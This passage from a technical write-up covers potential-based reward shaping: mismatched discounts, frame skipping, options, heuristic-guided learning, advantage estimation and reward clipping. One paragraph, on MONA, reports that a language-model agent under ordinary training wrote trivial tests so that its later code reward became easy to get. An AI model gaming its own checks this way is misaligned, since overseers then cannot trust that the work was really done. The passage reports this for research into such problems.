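A gentle landing on the pad scores roughly 20 + 141 + 100 = 261, minus the fuel penalty, which is about 30 for a hand-written controller according to a comment in the code. The shaping contributes the same amount however the lander got there. The incentive to rush appears only when a learner trains on these rewards with discounting.

Someone who wants to remove it should not apply the textbook formula blindly. The lander gets the +100 wherever it comes to rest, on the pad or off it. What makes the pad attractive is Φ(sₙ₋₁), which stays in the score because the code overwrites the last reward. With a terminal potential of zero and the full shaping term on the last step, Φ(sₙ₋₁) would cancel, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the pad. A better repair is to multiply the new potential by γ on ordinary steps and leave the last step alone. The discounted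 return is then

γⁿ⁻¹[Φ(sₙ₋₁) ± 100] − Φ(s₀) − discounted fuel,

which is the benchmark's own objective with discounting. A programmer can compute Φ from the eight numbers the agent observes. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* makes the repair easier, since it returns the shaping reward, the two fuel costs and the final ±100 as separate components.

In other benchmarks, the same code computes the task reward itself rather than a shaping term. BipedalWalker rewards a two-legged robot for walking. gmgn, a Rust port that mirrors the Gymnasium version, rewards the change in a potential that rises with the robot's forward position and falls slightly as its body tilts. According to Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* page, forward movement earns more than 300 points over the whole course. Moving forward is the task, so if a programmer turned the difference into correct potential-based shaping, the progress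 rewards would cancel and the robot would have no reason to walk. The same reasoning applies to PettingZoo's multi-robot version, which rewards the change in position of a package the robots carry.

The Ant task from NVIDIA's Isaac Gym simulator, which is included in the robot-learning package Rofunc, shows how much harm an unnecessary γ can do. Its potential is minus the distance to a target 1,000 metres away, divided by the time step dt, so the difference between successive potentials is the robot's speed towards the target. Multiplying the new potential by γ = 0.99 would add about 10/dt to the reward at every step. If dt is 1/60 of a second, this adds about 600 per step, compared with a progress reward of a few metres per second.

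If deleting the difference would still leave the agent a reason to do the task, the difference is a hint and needs the learner's discount. Otherwise, it is part of the task.

Users of general-purpose code have to make that distinction themselves. OmniGibson, a robot simulator from Stanford, has a reusable class called *potential_reward*. Its reward is the old potential minus the new one, because lower potentials are considered better. The class has a parameter for the size of the reward but none for a discount. If a designer adds this reward as a hint, with distance to the goal as the potential, any learner with γ below 1 has an incentive to rush.

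### A discount stored in two places

Shaping code that includes a discount can still use a different value from the learner's. Designers often put shaping in a wrapper, a layer of code around the environment that changes its rewards, and the wrapper needs its own copy of γ. Some libraries store a discount with the environment. For example, MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant* sets `gamma=0.99` by default for its Ant task. A stored value like this is safe only if the shaping code and the learner both read it.

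The learner's and wrapper's copies of γ often come to differ during tuning. Suppose a designer compares learners with γ = 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999, while the wrapper always uses 0.99. Only the 0.99 learner trains on a correctly shaped reward. It may perform best for that reason alone, and the designer will conclude that 0.99 suits the task.

Some training schedules raise γ gradually so that the agent learns about near rewards before distant ones. If γ rises from 0.95 to 0.999 while the wrapper stays at 0.99 and the potentials are positive, the agent first has an incentive to wait and later an incentive to rush. Updating the wrapper's γ along with the learner's solves the problem. Shaping then shifts the critic's target by −Φ at every value of γ, so changing γ does not disturb the part of the estimate that comes from shaping. A learner that reuses stored transitions also has to recompute the shaping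 term with the current γ at each update, because the stored reward may contain a term computed with an earlier γ.

### Frame skipping

Many environments repeat each action for several simulation steps and show the agent only the last state, a practice called frame skipping. Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a simulated walking robot, runs four simulation steps per action by default. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, uses ten steps per action, because its simulation runs at 1,000 steps per second and its controller acts 100 times per second.

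Let Φ₀ to Φ₄ be the potentials before and after four inner steps. The learner treats the whole group as one transition and multiplies the next value by γ once, so the correct shaping term is γΦ₄ − Φ₀. If the shaping code runs on every inner step, and the environment adds up the results without discounting, the agent gets

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + (γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + (γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + (γΦ₄ − Φ₃)
= γΦ₄ − Φ₀ − (1 − γ)(Φ₁ + Φ₂ + Φ₃).

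The last term is a residual that, with γ = 0.99 and potentials of about 5, subtracts 0.15 from the reward for each action and so encourages the agent to rush. An agent that stays at potential φ forever loses 3φ of discounted return, at any γ below 1. With ten inner steps, it loses 9φ. This error is larger than that from leaving out γ altogether, which would add only φ, and has the opposite sign. It is also hard to spot because the wrapper and the learner are both set to 0.99, so a check that compares the two settings will pass.

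If the inner steps are also discounted, the shaping rewards sum to γ⁴Φ₄ − Φ₀. This is right only if the learner multiplies the next value by γ⁴, and an ordinary learner multiplies it by γ. The simplest fix is to compute the potential only in the states where the agent chooses an action. Task rewards can still be summed over the inner steps, because that sum defines the task reward for one action.

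### Actions that last several steps

Some agents choose between whole routines, such as "go to the door", which researchers call options. An option may take a different number of steps each time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the value of starting option o in state s as

Q(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(s′)],

where k is the number of steps until the option ends in s′. *Multi-Timescale, Gradient Descent, Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Options* (2017) uses the same factor γᵏ in its version of Q-learning. The matching shaping term is therefore γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the program knows the right factor only once the option has finished.

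Suppose a doorway has potential 5, and an agent can reach it in 20 steps, either by one option or by 20 single actions along the same path. The two are equally good in the original task. If the shaping code applies γ = 0.99 once per decision, the option's shaping term includes 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 instead of the correct 0.99²⁰ × 5 = 4.09. The option therefore gets a bonus of 0.86 that the single actions do not, and the agent may choose it even where a different route is somewhat better. This error favours long options when potentials are positive and short ones when they are negative.

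It is also correct to run the shaping code on every step inside the option with an ordinary γ, provided the program then discounts the shaping terms along with the option's other rewards. The discounted terms telescope to γᵏΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The same calculation goes wrong under frame skipping, but it works here because the learner also discounts the next value by γᵏ.

### Several discounts at once

An agent may learn several value functions from the same experience, each with its own discount. A single shaped reward can match only one of those discounts. If the discounts are 0.9 and 0.99 and the shaping code uses 0.99, the value function with γ = 0.9 receives an extra 0.09Φ(s′) on every step, which adds up to a discounted total of 0.9φ for an agent that stays at potential φ forever. The learner needs the task reward, Φ(s) and Φ(s′) separately to build a shaping term for each value function.

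The factors can differ even without any discounting. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) trained some of their critics to estimate the expected total reward over every horizon from 1 to 1,024 steps. Each estimate for i steps adds the reward to the next state's estimate for i − 1 steps, with a factor of 1. The one-step estimate uses no next value, so its factor is 0. Correct shaping would therefore add −Φ(s) to the reward for the one-step estimate and Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for the others. If every estimate received Φ(s′) − Φ(s), each would include the potential of the state at the end of its horizon, and would favour actions that make that potential high.

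### When leaving out γ is right

The plain difference, which omits γ, is correct for undiscounted training on tasks that end. Such training is common for language models, where an episode is often a single answer or conversation. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this setting and shows that only differences between state potentials cancel. A bonus that depends on the action, such as a multiple of the log-probability that a model assigns to it, does not telescope and may change the best policy even when training is undiscounted.

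Language-model training sometimes uses discounting, and the configuration may contain more than one discount. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains language-model agents on household and shopping tasks that take many turns. It discounts returns by a factor η and potential differences by a separate γ, which is 1 by default. The two discounts don't have to match here, because *PGPO* uses the potential difference as a separate score for each action instead of adding it to the reward, and it does not claim policy invariance. The value of γ also makes almost no difference, because *PGPO* standardizes the scores among all actions taken from the same state. Each score is γ times the next potential minus the current potential, which is the same for all of those actions. Subtracting the average score removes the current potential, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ.

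In average-reward learning, the agent maximizes its long-run reward per step and does not discount. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines shaping as the next state's potential minus the current state's, and notes that this leaves the total reward around a loop unchanged. The differences telescope, so their average per step shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. Multiplying the next state's potential by a γ below 1 would be a mistake, because it would draw the agent towards states with low potential.

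The shaping code has to use the discount the agent learned with, even if the finished agent is scored with a different one. For example, researchers often report undiscounted returns for agents that learned with γ = 0.99, as in LunarLander, but the shaping code still has to use 0.99.

### A discount in the critic but not in the actor

Actor-critic algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used method, present a less clear case. In theory, the actor's update for step t has the form

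γᵗ × Q(sₜ, aₜ) × ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where the last factor is the direction that makes action aₜ more likely. The Q-values come from a critic with the same γ. Zhang and colleagues report that practitioners usually keep the discount in the critic but drop the γᵗ, so that late steps count as much as early ones. What the resulting update optimizes is an open problem. The 1999 theorem promises to preserve the best policy for a given discounted objective, and here nobody can say which objective that is.

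Under the matching rule, the shaping term in the usual code should still use the critic's discount, because the next state's value enters the update only through the critic's error, where that discount multiplies it. Once the critic has learned V − Φ, every error is the same with and without shaping, so shaping does not change the actor's update, whatever that update optimizes. This is true whether the actor multiplies the errors by γᵗ or by 1. A designer who leaves γ out of the shaping code because the actor is undiscounted adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) to every error.

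Setting the critic's discount to 1 would make the plain difference correct but is likely to reduce performance. Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on six simulated robot tasks with critic discounts of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, and measured undiscounted return. The best discount was always below 1, and a discount of 1 usually made the agent worse.

In one experimental variant, the critic computed its error by multiplying the next value by its discount γ, while the actor used a factor of 1 in its own error. No single shaping reward fits both. If the shaping code uses γ, the actor's error is off by −(1 − γ)Φ(s′). As with several value functions, the remedy is to use separate shaping terms, one for the critic and one for the actor.

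### Rewards written by language models

Automatic reward design makes the missing discount more likely. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, language models write a Python function that receives the observation, the action, the task reward, other information about the environment and a memory that lasts for the episode. The agents then train with PPO at γ = 0.99. A generated function could use the memory to store the last potential and reward progress, but it has no argument for the learner's discount. It could include the right γ only as a fixed number, which would be wrong if someone changed the learner's discount.

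It is safer to have the model judge states and ordinary code compute the shaping term. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) derives the potential Φ from the model's guidance and keeps the shaping term in the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If the code takes γ from the learner, the guarantee holds however poor the model's judgements are.

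## When a different discount is chosen on purpose

Some methods deliberately give the learner a lower discount than the one in the shaping term. The learner then has to look fewer steps ahead, which makes learning easier, and the residual reward makes up for the later rewards it now gives less weight. This works only if the potential is a good estimate of the return still to come, in the same units as the task reward. Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning and generalized advantage estimation both use this mismatch on purpose, with the same algebra as when it is a bug.

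### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a task with discount γ and a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the best return available from each state. They choose a number λ between 0 and 1, make the learner discount by λγ, and change its reward on each step to

r + (1 − λ)γh(s′).

With λ = 1, the task is the original one. With λ = 0, the learner considers only the next step and relies on h for everything after it.

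The extra reward is the residual of a mismatched shaping term. Suppose the shaping code uses h as the potential and γ as its discount, while the learner discounts by λγ. Adding and subtracting λγh(s′) gives

r + γh(s′) − h(s) = [r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)] + [λγh(s′) − h(s)].

The second bracket is the correct shaping term for a learner that discounts by λγ, so it cannot change the ranking of policies. Cheng and colleagues use only the first bracket as the reward. Dropping the second keeps the learner's values in the same range as in the original task.

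The learner's expected return is the same as if, after every step, it stopped with probability 1 − λ and received the discounted heuristic value γh(s′) in place of all later rewards. With λ = 0.95, it would stop after 20 steps on average.

If h equals the optimal value function V*, nothing is lost. Substituting V* for both the heuristic and the learner's estimate of the next state gives

r + (1 − λ)γV*(s′) + λγV*(s′) = r + γV*(s′),

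which is the value of the action in the original task. The same actions are therefore best at every λ.

A wrong h can change what the agent beside a goal worth 1 does. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, entering the goal is worth 1 and standing still forever is worth 0.83h. The agent enters if h has its true value of 1, but never enters if h = 5, because waiting is then worth 4.16. Raising λ shrinks the residual, and when λ is above about 0.9975, the agent enters even with h = 5.

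Code that omits γ also amounts to heuristic-guided learning. If the learner's discount is 0.99, the task is undiscounted and λ = 0.99. The potential would then have to approximate the undiscounted optimal value, which is 1 beside the goal, so a potential of 5 there is too high.

### How errors in the heuristic become bias

Cheng and colleagues split a policy's shortfall in the original task into regret, which arises because the learner has not fully solved the altered task, and bias, which arises because the altered task differs from the original. Lowering λ usually makes the regret easier to reduce, since short-horizon tasks need less data, but it gives errors in h more influence.

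If h is within ε of V* in every state, the bias is at most

ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)².

For γ = 0.99, the formula gives about 4ε at λ = 0.99, 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. It gives ε at λ = 1, although the bias there is exactly zero. Cheng and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the largest possible return for this γ is 100.

Adding the same constant to h in every state does not change the bias in a task that never ends, but it can change the best policy in a task that ends, just as it can when the shaping code omits γ. Multiplying h by a constant can change the best policy in either kind of task.

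Underestimates in the heuristic do harm in states that the optimal policy visits, but overestimates do harm wherever the agent goes. To rule out harm from overestimates, Cheng and colleagues define a heuristic as improvable if, in every state, some action has an expected r + γh(s′) of at least h(s). The value function of any policy meets this condition. A potential of 5 in a state next to a goal worth 1 does not, because entering the goal gives 1 and staying gives 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, both less than 5.

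An improvable heuristic can still be far too low. The negative distance to the goal is improvable, but it gives −20 when the agent is 20 steps from a goal worth 1. This underestimate made the agent in the earlier example jump into the pit.

A small example by Cheng and colleagues shows that a poor policy can supply a useful heuristic. An agent on a row of ten states can take a small reward on the left or go right, where it must take a loss before it is rewarded. At γ = 0.9, going right is best. With λ = 0.5 and no heuristic, the agent acts shortsightedly. Using the value function of a random policy as the heuristic corrects this behaviour, even though the random policy earns less from the starting state than the shortsighted one. The random policy's values rise and fall along the row in the same way as the optimal values. The shortsighted policy's own value function does not correct the behaviour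 at λ = 0.5.

### Testing the shorter horizon

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 random seeds per task, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, as the base learner. In one task, a robot arm received −1 per step until it came within 0.01 of a target. The heuristic was the current reward minus 100 times the distance to the target. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the learner's discount was λγ = 0.45, which shortened its effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount), from 10 steps to about 2. The method reached the best performance much faster than plain SAC or SAC with correct potential-based shaping from the same heuristic, both of which struggled to learn.

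For the other four tasks, Cheng and colleagues saved 50 policies from earlier SAC training and collected about 500,000 steps of data with them. They trained a neural network to predict the returns in these data and used it as the heuristic h. Learning was again faster overall with their method, but the gain was minor on HalfCheetah, a running task, and the learner may have settled on a worse solution in Swimmer. Correct shaping with the same heuristic did worse than no shaping. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to the changed reward scale and partly to the horizon, which correct shaping leaves at full length.

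One experiment varied λ on a hopping robot with γ = 0.999 to isolate the effect of the horizon. Performance was best with λ near 0.95, which gives an effective horizon of about 20 steps instead of 1,000. Performance fell when λ rose above 0.98, so the shorter horizon itself was helping.

The comparison with correct shaping is somewhat uneven. Cheng and colleagues tuned SAC without shaping and kept those settings for every method. They then searched 120 further configurations for the λ schedule but did not tune correct shaping separately.

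The method is also supposed to raise λ towards 1 during training, which would remove the mismatch, but the tuned schedules kept λ practically constant in three of the five tasks, including the arm and the hopper. For the hopper's settings, the bias bound is about 2,600ε, where ε is the error in the heuristic. The largest possible return under the theory's assumptions is 1,000, so an error of 0.4 is enough to make the bound meaningless. The evidence that the final policies were good is their measured return in the original task.

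### Generalized advantage estimation as shaping

In generalized advantage estimation, the critic's own value estimate V serves as the potential. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The critic's temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), is the task reward plus a shaping term with Φ = V. The estimator adds up these errors with a steeper discount:

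A = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe this as a shaped reward discounted by γλ. The shaping uses γ and the sum uses γλ, so the same split as before gives

A = Σ (γλ)ᵏ[rₜ₊ₖ + (1 − λ)γV(sₜ₊ₖ₊₁)] − V(sₜ), for k from 0 upwards.

The sum is the return from heuristic-guided learning with h = V. The last term is the same for every action in sₜ, so it does not change how the actions rank.

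When V is exact for the current policy, the first error includes all the lasting effects of an action, because V(sₜ₊₁) already accounts for them. Later errors average zero whatever the agent did at step t, so giving them less weight reduces noise without losing information. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17. If the errors have equal and independent noise, the variance of the sum falls by a factor of nearly six.

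When V is inaccurate, a λ below 1 introduces bias. Schulman and colleagues note that a γ below 1, by contrast, biases the update even when V is perfect, if the goal is undiscounted return. They found that the best λ was usually lower than the best γ. On a pole-balancing task with 21 random seeds, the best results came from γ between 0.96 and 0.99 and λ between 0.92 and 0.99. For a simulated walking biped, with nine seeds, the best ranges were 0.99 to 0.995 for γ and 0.96 to 0.99 for λ. Setting λ to 0, which uses only the first error, caused too much bias and poor performance.

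Here λ usually stays fixed and the bias shrinks as the critic improves, whereas in heuristic-guided learning h is fixed, so only a higher λ can reduce its influence. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* had already described a task with a reduced discount and a value function in its reward. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same reward formula as heuristic-guided learning, with the current policy's value function in place of h.

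Any further shaping that a designer adds to a heuristic-guided learner needs the discount λγ, whereas under generalized advantage estimation it still needs γ.

### Recent uses and difficulties

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, apply the idea to robots trained first in simulation. Their potential Φ is the value function learned in the simulator, and they truncate the real robot's return after H steps. The shaping terms telescope to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀). Correct shaping would remove γᴴΦ(s_H), but Yin and colleagues keep it so that the robot learns to reach states where Φ is high. Their version with SAC uses H = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.

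In the real world, hammering and pushing reached 100% success within an hour of fine-tuning, and inserting a table leg reached 70% within two hours. The method outperformed a version with the same shaped reward and the full horizon. If the simulator's value function is improvable in the real world and within ε of the true optimum, the loss from the heuristic is of order γᴴε for small H. An earlier bound without improvability was of order γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ), which is 100 times as large for γ = 0.99 and H = 1. However, nobody can check improvability in every real state, and the method never increases H to remove the bias. In simulated tests, the choice of H hardly mattered for walking but mattered a lot for putting a peg in a hole.

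The results of language-model training can depend heavily on the critic. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve competition mathematics with long written reasoning, using γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. They initialized the critic from a reward model, which had learned to score finished answers and rated early, incomplete text too low. This inflated the advantages of early tokens. The model's answers became shorter, and it scored only 5.6% on the test problems.

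Yuan and colleagues then pretrained the critic and used λ = 1 for its targets, while varying λ for the actor. Scores were 34.3% at λ = 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. With a better critic, the lower variance from setting the actor's λ below 1 outweighed the added bias.

How far λ can safely be lowered also depends on response length. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) advise against lowering λ in language-model training because of the bias it introduces. Yet in a comparison with two random seeds, λ = 0.999888 clearly outperformed λ = 1. They chose this value so that about 40% of the final reward's direct signal would reach the first token of an 8,192-token response. At λ = 0.95, practically none would, and training on the early tokens would depend entirely on the critic.

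A shorter horizon can also serve as a safety measure. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents with a discount of 0 and add a reward for actions that an overseer expects to be useful later, which they describe as a kind of reward shaping. In one experiment, a model first wrote test cases and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write trivial tests because these made the later reward easy to get, an incentive that training with a discount of 0 removed.

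The bias here is intended and permanent. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the agent may miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. The overseer's reward also must not depend on what happened after the action, which rules out a heuristic computed from the observed next state.

### Telling a method from a mistake

When the shaping code and the learner use different discounts, a reader can check whether the documentation mentions the mismatch, whether a named parameter controls it, and whether anything removes or bounds the resulting bias by the end of training.

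| Case | Parameter | What replaces the later rewards | What limits the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic-guided learning | λ | a heuristic h | raising λ to 1, or a small error in h |
| Generalized advantage estimation | λ | the critic's estimate | a more accurate critic |
| Simulation-guided fine-tuning | H | the simulator's value function | an improvable and accurate value function |
| γ left out by accident | none | whatever potential the designer chose | nothing, unless the potentials are small |

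A bound is informative only if someone has estimated the error in the potential. A potential such as a count of completed subgoals or a distance in metres may be a useful hint under correct shaping but a poor estimate of return.

In heuristic-guided learning, the shaping discount is always at least as high as the learner's. A shaping discount of 0.99 with a learner discount of 0.999 would require a λ of about 1.009, which is outside the method's range. Neither method justifies a mismatch in this direction.

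An accidental mismatch can be useful when the wrapper's discount is higher than the learner's. A wrapper with γ = 0.99 around a learner with γ = 0.95 is equivalent to heuristic-guided learning with λ of about 0.96. If the potential approximates the value function, correcting the wrapper to 0.95 may slow learning or worsen the result. A programmer who sees this happen should make λ an explicit setting, compare several values including 1, and judge the resulting policies on the original reward.

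## What clipping does to a shaped reward

A shaping term with the right discount can still fail if the training program alters the reward before the learner uses it. Clipping, a common alteration, replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. With limits of −1 and 1, a reward of −3 becomes −1, while a reward of 0.6 stays the same. Potential-based shaping relies on each loss of potential cancelling the gains that came before it. If the gains come in small steps and the loss comes all at once, clipping shrinks only the loss, and the agent can earn reward by repeating a loop.

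### Why training programs clip rewards

Clipping became well known through DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learned to play many Atari video games with the same training settings. Its reward was the increase in the game's score, and some games award far more points than others. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that DQN clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1 so that one learning step size would work reasonably well in every game.

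Clipping changes the task even without shaping. In Ms. Pac-Man, a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100, but after clipping both are worth 1 (*Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Most non-zero rewards in Atari games lie outside the clipping limits, so a clipped agent maximizes how often it scores instead of how much (*Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, 2016). According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), clipping can make the optimal behaviour impossible to learn.

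Limiting extreme rewards can help learning. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (Zhang, Wang and Gao, 2026) describes simulated robots trained to reach a target position and stay there. The reward was closeness to the target minus a penalty proportional to squared speed. With a penalty weight of 1, a two-link pendulum called Pendubot stayed balanced for 0.018 seconds. Capping the squared speed at 4 before applying the weight raised this to 5.72 seconds. A robot arm improved from 0.008 to 9.46 seconds.

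Most of the difference comes from the critic. It learns by reducing squared errors, so the very large penalties from rare moments of very high speed dominated its training. For Pendubot, the cap reduced the critic's mean squared error from about 26 million to about 1,000. These figures come from one random seed, but capping also helped both robots in a comparison over five seeds.

The cap applied only to the speed penalty, before the program added it to the rest of the reward. The penalty was not potential-based, so capping it could not break any cancellation. The experiment therefore does not show that clipping a total that includes a shaping term is safe. Removing the speed penalty also worked better than capping it, with times of 6.87 and 14.58 seconds in the same comparison.

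### A loop that should be worth nothing

Suppose an agent can stack five blocks. Each block raises the potential by 0.6, so a complete tower has a potential of 3. Knocking the tower over returns the potential to 0, and the agent can start again. When the tower is complete, the agent can also press a button that ends the episode with a task reward of 1. The learner and the shaping code both use γ = 0.99, and the program clips the total reward to between −1 and 1.

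| Step | Potential before and after | Shaping term | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 0 to 0.6 | 0.594 | 0.594 |
| Second block | 0.6 to 1.2 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| Third block | 1.2 to 1.8 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Fourth block | 1.8 to 2.4 | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Fifth block | 2.4 to 3 | 0.570 | 0.570 |
| Knocking the tower over | 3 to 0 | −3 | −1 |

After discounting, the five gains add up to

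0.594 + 0.582 + 0.570 + 0.559 + 0.548 = 2.853.

The fall comes five steps after the first block, so its weight is 0.99⁵ = 0.951. Without clipping, it contributes −3 × 0.951 = −2.853, and the loop is worth exactly 0. With clipping, it contributes −0.951, and the loop is worth 1.90.

The next pass starts six steps later, so its value carries a weight of 0.99⁶ = 0.941. An agent that stacks and topples blocks forever therefore collects

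1.902 / (1 − 0.941) = 32.5,

against a goal worth 1.

The residual reward from clipping is the clipped reward minus the original one. Here it is 0 on the first five steps and +2 on the fall. Discounting the +2 gives 2 × 0.951 = 1.90, the same value as before. The agent collects this +2 on every pass, so the incentive to loop grows without limit as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.999, looping forever is worth about 332. Leaving γ out of the shaping term is a milder error in this respect, because it cannot add more than the highest potential.

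Clipping also removes the task reward in this example. Pressing the button gives 1 − 3 = −2, which is clipped to −1, the same reward as for knocking over the tower, so the learner cannot tell success from failure by the reward. Building the tower once and pressing the button is worth 1.90, the same as one pass round the loop, but the agent can continue after the loop.

Increasing the task reward does not help. If pressing the button gave a task reward of 100, the reward on that step would be 97, which clipping would reduce to 1. Building and pressing would then be worth 3.80, still far below 32.5.

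Clipping can discourage a shortcut as well as encourage a loop because the limits, though symmetric, favour slow gains in potential and sudden losses. If the agent could place a finished tower in one move, it would earn a shaping reward of 0.99 × 3 = 2.97, clipped to 1, compared with 2.85 for placing the blocks one at a time. The agent would lose 1.97 per pass through a loop that gains potential in one jump and loses it gradually.

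### Clipping with negative potentials

When potentials are negative, clipping can make the agent stand still. In the earlier pit example, with Φ = −distance and γ = 0.99, correct shaping makes the 20-step walk to the goal worth 20.83, while standing still forever and stepping into the pit are each worth 20.

On the walk, the shaping reward falls from 1.19 on the first step to 1 on the last. Clipping at 1 makes the reward 1 on every step. It also removes the goal's reward, because the last step already gets 1 from shaping. The walk's discounted return is now 18.21.

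The reward for standing still is 0.2 per step, which is inside the clipping limits, so its total stays at 20. Clipping cuts the pit's single reward of 20 to 1. The agent therefore gets the most reward by staying where it started.

On the way to the goal, clipping removes the small extra amount in each step's shaping reward that offsets discounting, which is exactly what leaving out γ removes. But leaving out γ made the agent jump into the pit, whereas clipping makes it wait. It may not be possible to tell from the wrong behaviour alone which limit or formula caused it, since leaving out γ also makes an agent wait when the potentials are positive.

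### Signs, floors and squashing

Some programs keep only the sign of the reward, so that every positive reward becomes 1 and every negative one becomes −1. Others replace negative totals with 0. A gentler method passes the reward through a squashing function, a smooth curve that compresses large values more than small ones. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a widely used example, which Pohlen and colleagues introduced in 2018:

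h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz,

where ε is a small constant. Pohlen and colleagues apply this function to values, but a programmer could apply it to rewards instead. The table shows what each method would do to the block-stacking task, with ε = 0.

| Treatment of each reward | One pass round the loop | Looping forever | Building once and pressing the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
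| Clipping to between −1 and 1 | 1.90 | 32.5 | 1.90 |
| Replacing negative totals with 0 | 2.85 | 48.8 | 2.85 |
| Keeping only the sign | 3.95 | 67.5 | 3.95 |
| Squashing with h | 0.31 | 5.3 | 0.57 |

Keeping only the sign is the worst of these for the loop, because the five small gains together then count five times as much as the large loss. It also turns tiny discount corrections into full rewards. In the pit example, the reward for standing still rises from 0.2 to 1 on every step, so standing still forever is worth 100, compared with 18.21 for the walk.

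Squashing does less harm than clipping, but the agent can still gain net reward by going around the loop. This gain comes entirely from the curved part of the function, because the εz term scales every reward by the same constant and so preserves the cancellation.

LeggedGym-Ex, a framework for training legged robots, follows the conventions of the older package legged_gym. Its *legged robot config* page lists an option called `only_positive_rewards`, which is on by default and replaces a negative total with 0 after all reward terms are added up. Legged robots often receive penalties for high torque, jerky movement and bent joints, so a robot that cannot yet walk may lose reward on every step. It would then do best to fall over and end the episode. The floor at zero removes any gain from falling early.

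The same floor can remove the negative half of a shaping term. Jeon and colleagues found that potential-based rewards stayed centred around zero throughout training in their humanoid-running experiments, so negative values were normal. Whether a floor would cut them depends on the other rewards. Velocity tracking had weights of 10 and 5, while each shaping term had a weight of 1, so a robot that tracks its commanded speed well would usually earn enough to keep the total positive. A robot that has not yet learned to walk would earn little from tracking, so a floor would often cut its negative shaping rewards. The distortion would be greatest early in training, when the robot most needs shaping.

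A programmer can also put a floor on a single reward term. The sample code in LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* rewards forward speed per unit of power and sets negative values to zero. Copying that pattern for a shaping term would reward the agent for every gain in potential without penalizing losses, the same mistake that made Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle ride in circles.

**Squashing values instead of rewards.** In the method of Pohlen and colleagues, the learner stores squashed Q-values. For each update it converts the next state's value back to ordinary units, discounts it, adds the reward and squashes the result:

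h(r + γh⁻¹(Q(s′, a′))).

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* describes this method as the dominant way of handling unclipped Atari rewards. It suits shaping much better than squashing each reward, because the shaping terms are added in the original reward units and still telescope. If every action has a deterministic outcome, the ranking of actions stays the same, because h preserves the order of values.

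Random outcomes can break the guarantee. Suppose one action ends the episode with a reward of 1, while another ends it with 0 or 2.2, each half the time. The second is better on average, at 1.1. After squashing with ε = 0, the first is worth 0.414 and the second 0.394, so the learner chooses the first. If the current state has a potential of 3, the shaped rewards are −2 for the first action and −3 or −0.8 for the second. Their squashed values average −0.732 and −0.671, so the learner chooses the second. Shaping corrects the choice in this example, although it should not affect the choice at all.

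Learners that add several rewards before each update need to squash the total. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a multi-step formula that puts the sum outside the squashing function h. Code that followed it literally would squash each reward separately, and the shaping terms would no longer cancel.

### When clipping is harmless

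Clipping has no effect if the combined reward R + F stays within the limits on every transition the agent can reach. A designer can check this from the ranges of the task reward and the potential. Let the task reward lie between a and b, and let the potential lie between m and M, counting the terminal state's zero. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is then never below γm − M or above γM − m. Clipping is therefore safe if the limits include everything from

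a + γm − M to b + γM − m.

For the block-stacking task, a = 0, b = 1, m = 0 and M = 3, so the shaped reward ranges from −3 to 3.97. Clipping limits of −4 and 4 would be safe.

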